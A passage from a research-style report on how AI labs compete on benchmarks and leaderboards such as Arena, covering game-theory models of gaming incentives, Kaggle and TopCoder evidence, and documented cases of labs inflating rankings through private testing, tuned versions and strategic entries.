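If overtaking costs $15 million, only the even steps allow an equilibrium without gaming. Jumping two places isn't profitable either, because under the model's assumptions it costs at least as much as two separate steps, so a lab would spend at least $30 million to gain $20 million. But raising the first-place reward from $40 million to $46 million widens the top gap to $16 million, which is enough to make gaming worthwhile for the second lab.

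Smoother rewards don't always reduce gaming. When overtaking costs only $8 million, four labs have a reason to pass the lab just above them under even steps, but only the second-place lab does under winner-take-all. Lower labs might still jump straight to first place for the $100 million reward. Spreading rewards evenly removes the incentive to game only if the gaps between ranks are smaller than the cost of overtaking.

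Without an equilibrium, the labs' spending never settles. In the winner-take-all case, the second lab spends $15 million and moves into first place. The lab it passed can then gain $100 million by spending a little to retake the lead, and the second lab responds. Eventually the spending needed to lead approaches $100 million and one lab gives up. The other can then cut its spending, so overtaking it becomes cheap again.

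The theorem shows that labs won't settle on fixed amounts, but it doesn't give the amount of gaming that results. It also applies only if overtaking a rival takes less effort than the reward gap is worth, and nobody has made that comparison. The claim in the paper's abstract that current benchmarks produce games with no equilibrium depends on the same condition. On Winogrande, overtaking appears to take little effort, since a handful of training steps could change the order. But nobody has measured the reward gap. In one worked example, the researchers simply assume that a gap is worth 1,000 units of training effort to a lab.

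The March 2026 version of the paper also mistakenly attributes the arms race to "sufficiently flat" rewards in one sentence and to small reward gaps in a later one. Both statements contradict the theorem, which requires a large gap, and the paper's own discussion of it. If two places earned the same reward, no lab would have a reason to move from one to the other. The mistake may come from confusing reward gaps with score gaps, since a lab can overtake a model with a similar score with little effort. The abstract and lay summary that Chen and colleagues published with ICML, a machine learning conference, describe labs chasing small score improvements and don't mention flat rewards.

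### When larger rewards lead to better work

*Performance Manipulation* reaches what looks like the opposite conclusion, that fewer contestants manipulate their results when rewards are steeper. It models human contestants, such as job applicants or data scientists, but gives the race to develop language models as an example of such a contest.

Contestants in this model differ in ability and don't know one another's abilities. Each divides effort between creative work, such as designing a new method for the problem at hand, and mechanistic work, such as trying many settings of a standard method. An hour of creative work improves a skilled contestant's performance more than an unskilled one's, while an hour of mechanistic work helps everyone equally. Both kinds of work have diminishing returns, and luck also affects the result. Contestants earn a prize according to their rank, plus something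 for their performance itself, such as a better reputation.

Under the paper's definition, a contestant manipulates if the contest leads them to do more mechanistic work, but no more creative work, than they would do without prizes. This comparison is meant to isolate the effect of competition, because people would do some mechanistic work anyway.

A small example shows why larger prizes can reduce this kind of manipulation. Suppose the first hour of mechanistic work adds 10 points, the second 9, the third 8, and so on. For one contestant of limited ability, the first hour of creative work adds 6.5 points and the second 5.5. The contestant always spends the next hour on whichever kind of work adds more points. Larger prizes make longer work worthwhile.

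| Prizes | Hours worked | Mechanistic hours | Creative hours | Manipulation, as defined? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 0 | |
| Small | 4 | 4 | 0 | Yes |
| Larger | 5 | 4 | 1 | No |
| Very large | 7 | 5 | 2 | No |

With small prizes, the contestant spends the extra hour on mechanistic work because it still adds 7 points. With larger prizes, a fifth mechanistic hour would add only 6, so the contestant does better to switch to creative work, which is harder. In the paper's model, steeper rewards lead more contestants to reach this point, so fewer do mechanistic work alone. The least able contestants, who are the ones who manipulate, may never reach it.

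Better AI has the opposite effect, because it raises the return to mechanistic work. The paper finds that if AI becomes capable enough, everyone relies on mechanistic work, and performance no longer shows who is more able. It therefore recommends steeper rewards as AI improves.

### What the Kaggle data test

*Performance Manipulation* uses data from 28 contests held between 2010 and 2021 on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions. In each contest, contestants built a model to sort cases into two classes, with prize money of up to $100,000. The data also include about 1,500 code scripts that contestants had made public.

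The language model GPT-4.1 mini divided each script into blocks and labeled every technique as creative or mechanistic. A technique counted as mechanistic if any data scientist would write the same code as a default first move without knowing anything about the competition. For example, taking the logarithm of a variable was mechanistic, while extracting titles such as "Doctor" from passengers' names to estimate their age and status was creative. A stronger model, GPT-4.1, rechecked the techniques labeled creative and gave 63 percent of them the same label. The researchers used GPT-4.1's label where the two differed.

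The average script had about 13 mechanistic techniques and only one creative one. Within the same contest, players Kaggle classed as experts used 0.41 more creative techniques than other players and about as many mechanistic ones. Experts also scored 3.6 points higher on a 100-point measure of accuracy where guessing scores about 50. Each additional creative technique was associated with a score 0.86 points higher for non-experts and about 1.3 points higher for experts. For non-experts, each additional mechanistic technique was associated with a score about 0.05 points higher.

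These results fit the idea that creative work depends on ability and mechanistic work doesn't. They aren't strong evidence of cause and effect, since experts may also have faster computers or know more about the subject. Only about 3 percent of entries had public code, and people who share code may be unusual. Kaggle also decides who is an expert by how popular their shared code is.

The data don't test the claim about rewards. The main regressions compare experts with non-experts within each contest, where everyone faces the same prizes, so they exclude any differences between contests, including prize money. The scripts also can't show how much manipulation there was, because manipulation is defined relative to what each person would have done without a contest, and every script came from a contest.

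The claim that steeper rewards reduce manipulation is, for now, a theoretical result. A test would have to compare contests with different prizes. The 28 contests in the sample vary in prize money, from none to $100,000, and in number of prizes, from one to eight. But the sample is small, and contests with larger prizes may have set harder problems or attracted better players.

### Why the two papers disagree

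In Chen and colleagues' model, labs can't improve the underlying quality of their AI systems, so a larger reward can increase only benchmark-specific effort. In *Performance Manipulation*, contestants can also do creative work, and a larger reward increases that too.

The papers also measure different things. *Performance Manipulation* counts the contestants who respond to competition with mechanistic work alone, not how much of it they do. In the table of hours above, the contestant stops manipulating when the prizes become larger, but does the same amount of mechanistic work, and does more when the prizes become very large. In the model, steeper rewards never reduce mechanistic work, because they make every contestant aim for at least as high a performance, and with diminishing returns, a higher target never requires less of either kind of work.

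If mechanistic work stands for benchmark-specific effort, the two papers don't conflict on how the amount of that effort responds to rewards. Neither model gives a reason to expect less of it when the reward for first place is larger. The equivalence is imperfect, because trying many settings can make an AI model better in general as well as on the test. Even so, a result about how many contestants do only mechanistic work is no reason to worry less about how much effort goes into gaming.

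*Performance Manipulation* also defines "steeper" narrowly. One reward scheme is steeper than another only if every step between neighboring places is at least as large as in the other. In the paper's example, rewards of 6, 4, 3 and 0 are steeper than 6, 5, 4 and 3 because the steps are 2, 1 and 3 instead of 1, 1 and 1. The reward for first place is 6 in both schemes.

By that definition, winner-take-all isn't steeper than the even steps in the five-lab table, because its other three steps are zero even though its top step is $100 million instead of $10 million. The paper's result therefore doesn't support moving a fixed amount of reward from the lower places to the top. It does cover raising the reward for first place alone, which also makes Chen and colleagues' condition harder to satisfy.

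Which contest model fits a lab better probably depends on how far ahead the lab is planning. A few weeks before a release, the AI model is mostly finished, and extra preparation for the benchmark may be the only way to gain a place. Over several years, a lab can hire researchers and try new training methods, so a valuable first place could also encourage real progress. The same reward could plausibly fund both better research between releases and more gaming just before each one.

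In *Performance Manipulation*, creative work responds to larger rewards because it raises measured performance. Abstaining doesn't raise the score on a leaderboard that counts only right answers, so even this more hopeful result gives little reason to expect larger rewards to improve reliability there.

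## What changes when more labs compete, or when they are closer together?

The number of labs near the top of a leaderboard and the distance between their scores often change at the same time, but they can affect incentives in opposite ways. Adding equally strong labs to the contest for first place makes each lab less likely to win, and an extra point usually raises its chance of winning by less. But if the same labs' scores move closer together, an extra point is more likely to change who wins.

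### More labs of equal strength

The earlier tournament between two equal labs can be extended to *N* equal labs. Each lab's score is still its effort plus normally distributed luck with a standard deviation of 1, and first place earns *G* more than any other place. *The shape of luck and competition in winner-take-all tournaments* (Ryvkin and Drugov, 2020) analyzes this kind of contest for any number of players. The next four steps derive the value of an extra point.

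1. Equal labs choose equal effort, so the luckiest lab wins.
2. A little more effort changes a lab's result only if its luck would otherwise have fallen just short of the best luck among its *N* − 1 rivals.
3. The chance of this, per point of extra score, is the average height of the bell curve at the best rival's luck.
4. For normal luck, integration by parts turns that average into *m* / *N*, where *m* is the average luck of the luckiest of *N* labs. The incentive per point is therefore β = *Gm* / *N*.

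The last column below uses the earlier invented example, in which first place is worth $70 million more than second.

| Equal labs | Average luck of the luckiest (*m*) | Incentive per unit of *G* (*m* / *N*) | Value of a point if *G* is $70 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.282 | $19.7 million |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.282 | $19.7 million |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.233 | $16.3 million |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.154 | $10.8 million |
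| 20 | 1.87 | 0.093 | $6.5 million |

The incentive falls because any one lab is less often in a near-tie for first place. The luckiest of 19 rivals is typically about 1.8 standard deviations above average, and a lab's own luck is seldom close to that. Adding a third lab to a contest between two doesn't change the incentive, because the bell curve is symmetric. A lab is as likely to nearly tie with the luckier of two rivals as with the unluckier, so either near-tie is as likely as one with a single rival.

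A smaller β reduces real improvement as well as gaming. In the version of the tournament with several activities, β multiplies all of them, so going from two labs to ten cuts each lab's gaming and useful work by 45 percent. More entrants therefore need not inflate each model's score further. The total across all labs still rises. If costs are half the square of effort, ten labs together do 2.7 times as much of each activity as two.

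Much of that extra work is wasted if customers use only the winner's model. In the earlier example with a reward gap of about 3.5, society gains 1 after costs with two labs and 0.5 with three. With five, the labs' combined costs slightly exceed the value of the winning model.

Weaker incentives could improve reliability but reduce ability. In the crowding-out example with θ at 0.5, a β of 1 led a lab to build 0.67 units each of ability and reliability. Suppose this β comes from a contest between two labs, and eight equal labs then join without changing the reward. β falls to 0.55, which raises reliability to 0.97 but lowers ability to 0.06.

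### How the shape of luck matters

These results depend on luck following a bell curve. If luck is uniform, with every value in a range equally likely, a near-tie is as likely at the top of the range as in the middle, and each lab's incentive stays the same however many equal labs join. Ryvkin and Drugov show that for some distribution of luck, every prediction about the number of players reverses.

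Heavy-tailed luck, in which extreme results are fairly common, can make even the labs' total effort fall as more of them compete. In one example with quadratic costs and a prize of 1, total effort is 2 / (*N* + 1), so it drops from 0.67 with two players to 0.18 with ten. They know of only one experiment that varied the distribution of luck, by List and colleagues. Individual effort followed the theory's predictions, but none of its three distributions had a heavy tail.

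The shape that fits AI labs probably depends on the source of the luck. A test score averages over many questions, so luck in the choice of questions should be roughly normally distributed. Luck in research may be heavy-tailed, because a few discoveries matter far more than the rest. If so, extra competitors could discourage long-term research more than they discourage test preparation.

When luck plays no part, a contest between equals becomes an all-pay auction. Fang, Noe and Strack (2020), in *Turning Up the Heat*, prove that if contestants are equal and each extra unit of effort is harder than the last, adding contestants always discourages effort. In a constructed example, first place is worth 50, other places are worth nothing, and a lab's payoff is its prize minus half the square of its effort. No fixed amount of effort is stable, because a rival could always beat it by a little, so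 each lab chooses its effort at random. Average effort per lab is 6.7 with two labs, 3.3 with five and 1.8 with ten.

The fall has two causes. On average, the labs together spend as much as the reward is worth, so each lab spends 25 when there are two labs but only 5 when there are ten. Spending also becomes more uneven. With ten labs, each usually spends very little and occasionally spends a lot. Because each additional unit of effort costs more than the last, this uneven spending produces an average of only 1.8 units of effort, while a steady 5 would produce 3.2.

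Fang and colleagues find that more unequal prizes discourage effort too. With three labs in this example, splitting the 50 equally between first and second place would raise average effort from 5.0 to 5.6. But this result depends on the model. With enough normally distributed luck, the same split would halve each lab's incentive. In *Optimal Prize Design in Parallel Rank-order Contests*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) also favor a single prize when contestants know only their own skill and costs are proportional to effort.

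### Evidence from programming contests

*Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) tested the effect of extra rivals using data from TopCoder, a company that ran online programming contests. Contestants had 75 minutes to solve three problems. TopCoder split each event's entrants, typically several hundred, into virtual rooms of up to 20, and any cash prize depended on rank within the room.

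Nearly all rooms had 15 to 20 contestants, and the number varied partly because some people signed up but didn't appear. The researchers could therefore compare rooms that tackled the same problem with different numbers of rivals, while adjusting for contestants' past ratings. Their data covered 645 problems and 9,661 room-problem combinations.

Each additional rival lowered a room's average score by about 4.6 points. The average was about 283, so five more rivals would lower it by roughly 8 percent. The room's top score fell by only 0.9 points per rival, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from no change. With more contestants, there is a better chance that one of them finds an unusually good solution, which can make up for everyone trying less hard.

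The effect of adding a rival also depended on the type of problem. Each extra rival lowered the top score by about 5.5 points on problems that drew on a single area of knowledge and had a standard method, but raised it by about 2.2 points on problems that combined several areas, where the best approach was less obvious.

The best AI model might likewise improve as more labs try different approaches, even if each lab tries less hard. But a higher top score isn't always evidence of a better model. A lab that gets lucky in its research really has found something, but if the luck lies in the choice of test questions, adding labs only makes the winner's curse worse. In the table above, the luckiest of 20 labs gains 1.87 points from luck, compared with 0.56 for the luckier of two.

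The equal-lab theory also leaves out how contestants of different skill respond to more rivals. *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments* (Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti, 2015) analyzed 755 TopCoder contests with cash prizes and random assignment to rooms. Most contestants did worse when they had more rivals, but the most skilled did better. According to the paper's theory, the weakest have little chance of winning anyway, so another rival hardly matters to them. Those in the middle face more rivals of similar skill and reduce their effort. The strongest can win with much less effort than the prize is worth to them, so extra effort to stay ahead is still worthwhile.

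When new labs enter, a lab with a clear lead might therefore work harder while labs in the middle cut back. The comparison is loose, since a programmer's concentration over 75 minutes is very different from a lab's budget. The first study also mostly compared rooms of 15 to 20 people, so it can't show what happens when a contest grows from two serious competitors to five.

### Labs with different strengths

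Labs with similar overall scores can be good at different things. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* models labs that divide their investment among several abilities, such as math and writing. A lab's payoff is its win rate (its average chance of beating a rival, across all rivals and abilities) minus its costs. The evaluator sets the weight of each ability.

This lab gains from every win and gets no bonus for first place. Adding another equally strong rival doesn't change the value of an extra point, because the rival is only one more opponent in the average. In the table of equal labs, the incentive falls because only one winner gets the reward.

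The model has an equilibrium if returns to investment diminish quickly enough relative to how much a small lead raises the chance of winning. If the slightest lead almost always wins, labs can keep leapfrogging one another, much as in the earlier no-equilibrium theorem.

Labs that turn investment into ability in the same way have an equilibrium in which they build identical models. Nearly identical labs build nearly identical models if the equilibrium is stable enough that small differences between labs don't cause large differences in investment. Labs build different kinds of models when the cost of improving each ability differs enough between them, and when the difference in their results isn't just that one lab is better at everything.

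One of the paper's examples has two labs and two equally weighted abilities, which could be math and writing. The first lab gets four times as much from an investment in math as the second does, and the second has the same advantage in writing. Each lab's ability in a subject is its productivity there (1 for its strength, ¼ for its weakness) times log(1 + *x*), where *x* is its investment in that subject. Each unit of investment costs 1/18.

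In equilibrium, each lab invests one unit in its strong subject and nothing in its weak one. It wins two-thirds of comparisons in its strong subject and one-third in its weak one, so each lab wins half overall. A little more investment in the strong subject would raise the win rate by exactly what it costs, while the first investment in the weak subject would return only half its cost. The labs would keep specializing as long as each was at least twice as productive in its strong subject as in its weak one.

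Labs that use different methods can still produce similar models. In another example, one ability has a weight of 0.65 and the other 0.35. Two labs invest in entirely different kinds of work, but both kinds mainly improve the more heavily weighted ability. The resulting models have almost the same balance of abilities.

Labs with different strengths can specialize only in abilities that somebody rewards, so a lab that is unusually good at abstaining gains no advantage where abstaining earns no credit.

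### What Arena's data show

The paper compared these ideas with Arena ratings from March 2024 to September 2026, covering 422 models from 59 organizations. It used the eight categories that Arena reported throughout that period: coding, math, hard prompts, instruction following, creative writing, longer queries, multi-turn conversations and English. None of them directly measures whether a model abstains when it should.

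The top of the leaderboard became much more crowded. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53 percent, the gap to the twentieth by 61 percent, and the gap to the fiftieth by 66 percent. Labs releasing more models can't fully explain this, because the number of developers within 100 points of the leader also rose 2.4-fold.

Labs tended to improve most in the categories where they were furthest behind the best rival. Across 106 occasions when one of 12 developers replaced its top model, the new model typically gained an extra 4.8 points in a category for each additional 10 points by which the old one had trailed. Chance could explain some of this, since a score that was low by luck tends to recover. But the main estimate corrects for rating noise, and a separate check with randomly divided votes suggested that noise alone would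 produce an effect of only about 1 point.

It is less clear that competition caused the catching up. When the researchers separated a lab's own weakness from its rival's strength, a stronger rival didn't predict a better new model. Labs may find it easier to fix their worst weaknesses, however strong their rivals are.

Labs kept some of their relative strengths and weaknesses over time. After adjusting for each lab's overall strength and each category's difficulty, 29 of 104 lab-category pairs stayed on the same side of average in every quarter. Anthropic's models were consistently weaker in English than its other results would suggest, and Cohere's were stronger in creative writing. Specialization grew and then declined, but the labs didn't converge on a common profile.

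### Why small gains matter more at a crowded frontier

When models' scores are closer together, the same gain can move a lab up more places. Suppose ten models are evenly spaced, with the tenth 100 points behind the first, so each is about 11 points from the next. A 10-point gain is then worth 0.9 of a place on average. If the gap between first and tenth shrinks by 53 percent, as it did on Arena, the models are about 5 points apart and the same gain is worth 1.9 places. If each place pays $10 million more than the one below, the gain's value rises from about $9 million to $19 million.

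Luck makes the change less abrupt, but how close the labs are still matters. The next table is for the two-lab tournament again, this time with one lab ahead before luck is added.

| Lead, in standard deviations of luck | Incentive per unit of *G* | Value of a point if *G* is $70 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.282 | $19.7 million |
| 1 | 0.220 | $15.4 million |
| 2 | 0.104 | $7.3 million |
| 3 | 0.030 | $2.1 million |

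When one of two labs is three standard deviations ahead, an extra point rarely changes the winner, so neither lab gains much from it. If the two draw level, a point becomes more than nine times as valuable. If three more equal labs then join, the value of a point falls to $16.3 million for each lab, which is still almost eight times its value when the two labs were far apart. In this example, the distance between labs has a larger effect than the number of labs. Labs too far behind to win barely affect the value of a point, so the length of a leaderboard is a poor measure of how intense the competition is.

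Crowding also makes labs less likely to refrain from gaming. Closer scores usually reduce the effort needed to overtake a rival. Benchmark-specific work too weak to close a 50-point gap may be enough to close a five-point one. Once the reward gap outweighs the effort of overtaking, Chen and colleagues' equilibrium without gaming disappears.

All this assumes that the rewards for rank stay the same while the scores converge. If the reward gap shrank as fast as the score gap, an extra point would be worth no more than before. OpenRouter usage has spread over more models and developers, which is consistent with a shrinking reward gap but doesn't prove it.

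## How have labs climbed leaderboards without building better models?

On a crowded leaderboard, a small gain in score can move a model past several rivals, and a lab can get that gain without building a better model. It can test many versions and publish the luckiest, enter a version tuned to voters' tastes, train for the kind of question a test asks, or change which other models are in the ranking. Labs have tested many versions in private, and Meta once advertised the score of a version it didn't release. Most of what we know about the other methods comes from experiments and simulations.

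### Publishing the best of many versions

Arena lets a lab enter unreleased models under anonymous labels and tells only the lab how they scored. The lab can then release whichever version did best. Singh and colleagues tried to measure how common this was by combining records of 2 million battles (head-to-head comparisons), covering 243 models from 42 providers. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on Arena.

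Arena leaves private tests out of the data it publishes, so the researchers collected about 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models which company had made them. They counted 27 versions from Meta, the figure mentioned earlier, and 10 from Google. These counts are approximate because models sometimes name the wrong company. They may also be too low because they exclude Arena's specialized leaderboards. The researchers found another 16 versions from Meta on the leaderboard for questions about images.

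Testing 27 versions would help a lab even if all of them were equally good. If luck is normally distributed, as in the earlier tournament, each version's luck is below *x* standard deviations with probability Φ(*x*), so all 27 are below *x* with probability Φ(*x*)²⁷. That probability reaches one-half when *x* is about 1.95, so the top-scoring version has an even chance of scoring at least 1.95 standard deviations too high. The average excess is slightly larger, about 2.0, because the luckiest version is occasionally far above 1.95.

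The size of this effect in Arena points depends on the number of votes. With 1,000 votes, the minimum before Arena lists a model, one standard deviation is about 11 points, assuming equally strong opponents and no tie votes. With 3,000 votes, it is about 6 points.

| Equally good versions tested | Expected excess of the best, in standard deviations | With 1,000 votes each | With 3,000 votes each |
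|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

A few points can move a model several places. The identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B described earlier finished 17 points apart, with four other models between them. Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Models in that part of the leaderboard were roughly four points apart, so an excess of 22 points would raise a model about five places. These two pairs are the study's only measurements on the live site, and Meta hasn't published the scores of its 27 versions.

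The study's larger figures come from simulations. One passage reports a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, while another reports about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena, as Arena was then called, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the researchers had chosen the spread of the simulated scores. The objection is fair because the spread determines the size of the gain. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 points in the table.

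LMArena also correctly pointed out that the identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so their scores gave no evidence of a real difference. But a lab that publishes only the higher score still benefits from the error, because most readers look at the rank.

The advantage fades as new votes arrive. Suppose a version's score is 22 points too high after 1,000 private votes. If Arena combines those votes with 2,000 new ones, the excess falls to about 7 points. If it counts only the new votes, the excess disappears. Either way, the lab may already have used the higher score in its launch announcement.

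### Who gets the battles and the data

Private tests also give a lab data, because a lab that runs its own model for Arena sees every prompt users send to that model. When Singh and colleagues increased their versions on the site from one to three, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9 to 19.4 percent. Under LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, a lab that tested an unreleased model could also receive up to 20 percent of the votes.

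Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 percent of Arena's data and Google 19.2 percent, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) received 29.7 percent between them. Arena also showed some labs' models much more often than others'. A single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34 percent of battles on its busiest day, compared with at most 3.3 percent for a model from Reka, a small startup.

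LMArena replied that open models accounted for 40.9 percent of battles, and accused the study of counting only 8.8 percent. The study's total is close to LMArena's. It counts fully open-source models, which had 8.9 percent, separately from open-weight ones, and together they come to 38.6 percent. LMArena acknowledged showing the best models more often, and said it did so to give users a better experience. That is a reasonable aim for a free chat service, but the practice gives labs already at the top more data they can use to stay there.

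### The Llama 4 case

Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. In the launch announcement, Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmed Al-Dahle, promoted Llama 4 Maverick by citing an Arena score of 1,417 for "an experimental chat version" (quoted in Willison, 2025). That version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*. Meta released a different version of Maverick to the public.

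Arena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles and adding the public version to the site. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was customized to appeal to human voters. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* describes the answers in those battles as longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. *Meta's Maverick AI Falls Short in LM Arena Benchmark Rankings* reports that the public version ranked well behind the top models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

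Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later told an interviewer that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) quotes the remark as an admission of manipulation. The comment is brief, and LeCun had left Meta when he made it, but it fits what Arena found.

The customization is a likelier cause of Maverick's second place than the 27 private versions, because luck of the size in the table probably wouldn't account for such a large difference between two versions. Voters apparently preferred the experimental model's answers, so its score may have been a fair measure of that model. The score was misleading because customers who chose Maverick for its rank got a different model.

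### What Arena changed afterward

LMArena promised in its reply to mark a score as provisional if the lab had tested more than 10 versions at once, until the model had received 2,000 new votes after its release. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the tag introduced on September 18, 2025 applies more broadly, to any model that a lab tested anonymously before release, but it lasts until there are "enough" new votes, with no number specified.

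Another rule deals with the Llama 4 problem. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires a lab that wants a model listed shortly before its release to confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model if the two differ.

Labs still test many versions of a model. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every tested version's score and limit how many versions a lab could test, for example to three at a time. Under the current rules, Arena still allows multiple versions, shares the results only with the lab, and lets the lab withdraw a version before its test ends.

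LMArena responded that any lab could do this, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. But it also promised to state explicitly in a future policy that every lab could test several versions, which suggests that the old policy hadn't made this clear. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic labs during the months they studied.

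### Training on the test task

When a lab's training data include a benchmark's questions, the model can score well by remembering the answers. A lab can also train on the test task without seeing any of those questions. It uses what it knows about the test to choose similar training material, such as thousands of multiple-choice biology questions before a multiple-choice biology exam. A search of the training data for copied test questions would then find nothing. Gordienko and colleagues credit the term "training on the test task" to a 2025 paper by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues.

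Outsiders can rarely check for either practice, because the leading labs keep their training data secret. Branford and Kraft describe FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems that OpenAI paid the research group Epoch AI to create. The two organizations kept the arrangement secret until OpenAI announced its o3 model and advertised its FrontierMath score. OpenAI promised only verbally not to train on the problems. Outsiders could not verify that it kept the promise, though none of this shows that OpenAI broke it.

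Singh and colleagues tested how much a lab could gain by training on data from Arena. They trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model for the same number of steps, varying only the share of training examples that came from Arena battles. They then compared each copy with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from Arena, with GPT-4o as the judge.

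| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30 percent | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70 percent | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The copy without Arena data lost to Llama about three-quarters of the time, and the copy with the most Arena data matched it. Scores on MMLU fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains were specific to Arena. The evidence is suggestive, but MMLU tests knowledge, and a model could get better at answering people's questions in general without learning new facts. A test on conversations from another source would have been more informative.

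LMArena objected that the judge was a language model and that ArenaHard is a fixed set of prompts, so the result doesn't show what would happen on Arena itself. But the live site also resembles a fixed test in part, because some prompts repeat. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3 percent of the prompts they received in December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025, so a lab that trains on last month's prompts is training partly on next month's test questions.

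The best evidence about rank is still Chen and colleagues' estimate, described earlier, that 18 extra training steps were enough to change the order of models on Winogrande. To cancel such advantages, they propose giving every model the same preparation before the test, a method called tune-before-test. Both experiments show that a little preparation can have a large effect, but neither measures how many places any real lab has gained this way.

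### Changing who else is in the ranking

A lab can also raise its model's rank by adding other models to the leaderboard. In the constructed example below, model B beats model A in 60 percent of their battles, but A beats a weak model, C, more often than B does. If every pair of models has the same number of battles, Arena's method ranks models in the same order as their average win rates.

| Model | Against its rival (A or B) | Against C | Average win rate | Average after adding a copy of C |
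|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 70% | 55.0% | 60.0% |
| B | 60% | 55% | 57.5% | 56.7% |

Adding a second copy of C moves A past B into first place, even though voters' preferences haven't changed. The ranking changes because a single score per model doesn't fit these votes. If it did, B would beat C about 78 percent of the time, and adding copies of C would never put A first.

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) call this strategic nomination in *Leaderboard Hacking*. They tested it on a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models. For each model, they found the competitor whose presence helped it most, added as many as 10 copies of that competitor, and recalculated the ranking. One model rose from 19th to 4th. Most gains were between one and seven places, and the average was 2.7. Models just below a cluster with slightly higher scores were the easiest to move.

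For ethical reasons, the researchers simulated this instead of trying to move a model on the live site. They assumed that each copy would get the same results as the original. Ten copies of a weak model would be conspicuous, and Arena's current rules would make them hard to enter, since the site lists only publicly available models from the companies that built them. Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of manipulations needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset, and Arena's main text leaderboard has more than 5 million votes.

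The same effect can occur without anyone planning it. When Fleisig and colleagues removed whole families of models from the data, such as all the Claude models, some of the remaining models moved by up to four places relative to each other. Removing the same number of battles at random produced some of this movement, but not all of it. A lab that releases many models for ordinary commercial reasons may therefore be changing its rivals' ranks.

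Entering copies of its own model helps a lab for a different reason. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, prove that it can help even if a single number per model describes voters' preferences perfectly. Each copy receives different votes, so the copies' scores differ by chance, and the lab benefits from whichever scores highest. If ten labs each enter one equally good model, each has a 10 percent chance of coming first. If one of them enters five copies, its chance rises to 5 in 14, or 36 percent.

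A copy also gives every other model a new opponent, which could help or hurt the lab that entered it. Hays and colleagues show that this effect is small when there are many votes. Entering a copy is therefore worthwhile if there are enough models and votes, the model has a real chance of winning a leaderboard the lab cares about, and the lab isn't already sure to win it. Unlike the private versions, these copies all appear in the public ranking, so a rule against hiding scores wouldn't stop labs from entering them.

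Hays and colleagues estimated the size of the gain by simulating new votes, taking Arena's published scores from January 1, 2026, as the models' true strengths. In the simulation, some models gained seven or more places from a single copy. The gains were largest on specialized leaderboards, such as the one for coding, where each pair of models had met 30 times or fewer. The live evidence is much more limited and comes mainly from the two Aya-Vision-8B copies. Hays and colleagues propose a remedy, You-Rank-We-Rank, that requires each lab to say in advance which of its models is best.

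Voters can also manipulate the ranking. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, calculated that reversing three of 57,477 Arena votes would change which model came first. So few were needed because the top two models were almost tied and the researchers could pick the most influential votes with hindsight. Across their datasets, moving one model above another by more than the margin of error took about 13 times as many changes on average.

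### How many tasks would a lab have to rig?

Many fixed benchmarks are collections of smaller tests, which should make them harder to game. Gordienko and colleagues calculated how many of those tests a lab would have to train on to move a given model into first place. They treated each test as a voter that ranks the models, and training on a test as bribing that voter. They used results from 22 models on MMLU's 57 subjects and 4,507 models on the 24 reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard.

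How much a lab gains by training on part of a benchmark depends on how the leaderboard combines the results. If the leaderboard averages the scores on MMLU's 57 subjects, a model 5 percentage points behind the leader needs 57 × 5 = 285 more points in total to catch up. If training on a subject raises the model's score on it from 40 to 100, the model gains 60 points per subject, so training on five subjects is enough.

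A leaderboard can instead use the average win rate, which is the share of models that a model matches or beats on each subject, averaged over all subjects. A jump from 40 to 100 then counts only for the rivals the model passes on that subject. The lab has to overtake rivals on many subjects, because huge gains on a few can't make up the difference. The table gives the share of tasks a lab would need for the median model, which is typically far from the top.

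| How the leaderboard combines tasks | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 28% | 54% |
| Median score | 40% | 50% |
| Majority of tasks against each rival | 51% | 50% |
| Average win rate | 78% | 92% |

A model already close to first place usually needs less training to reach it. If MMLU ranks models by average score, three of the 22 models (14 percent) would rank first after training on five subjects or fewer. If it ranks them by average win rate, only one model (5 percent) would, and it must be the current leader, which needs no training.

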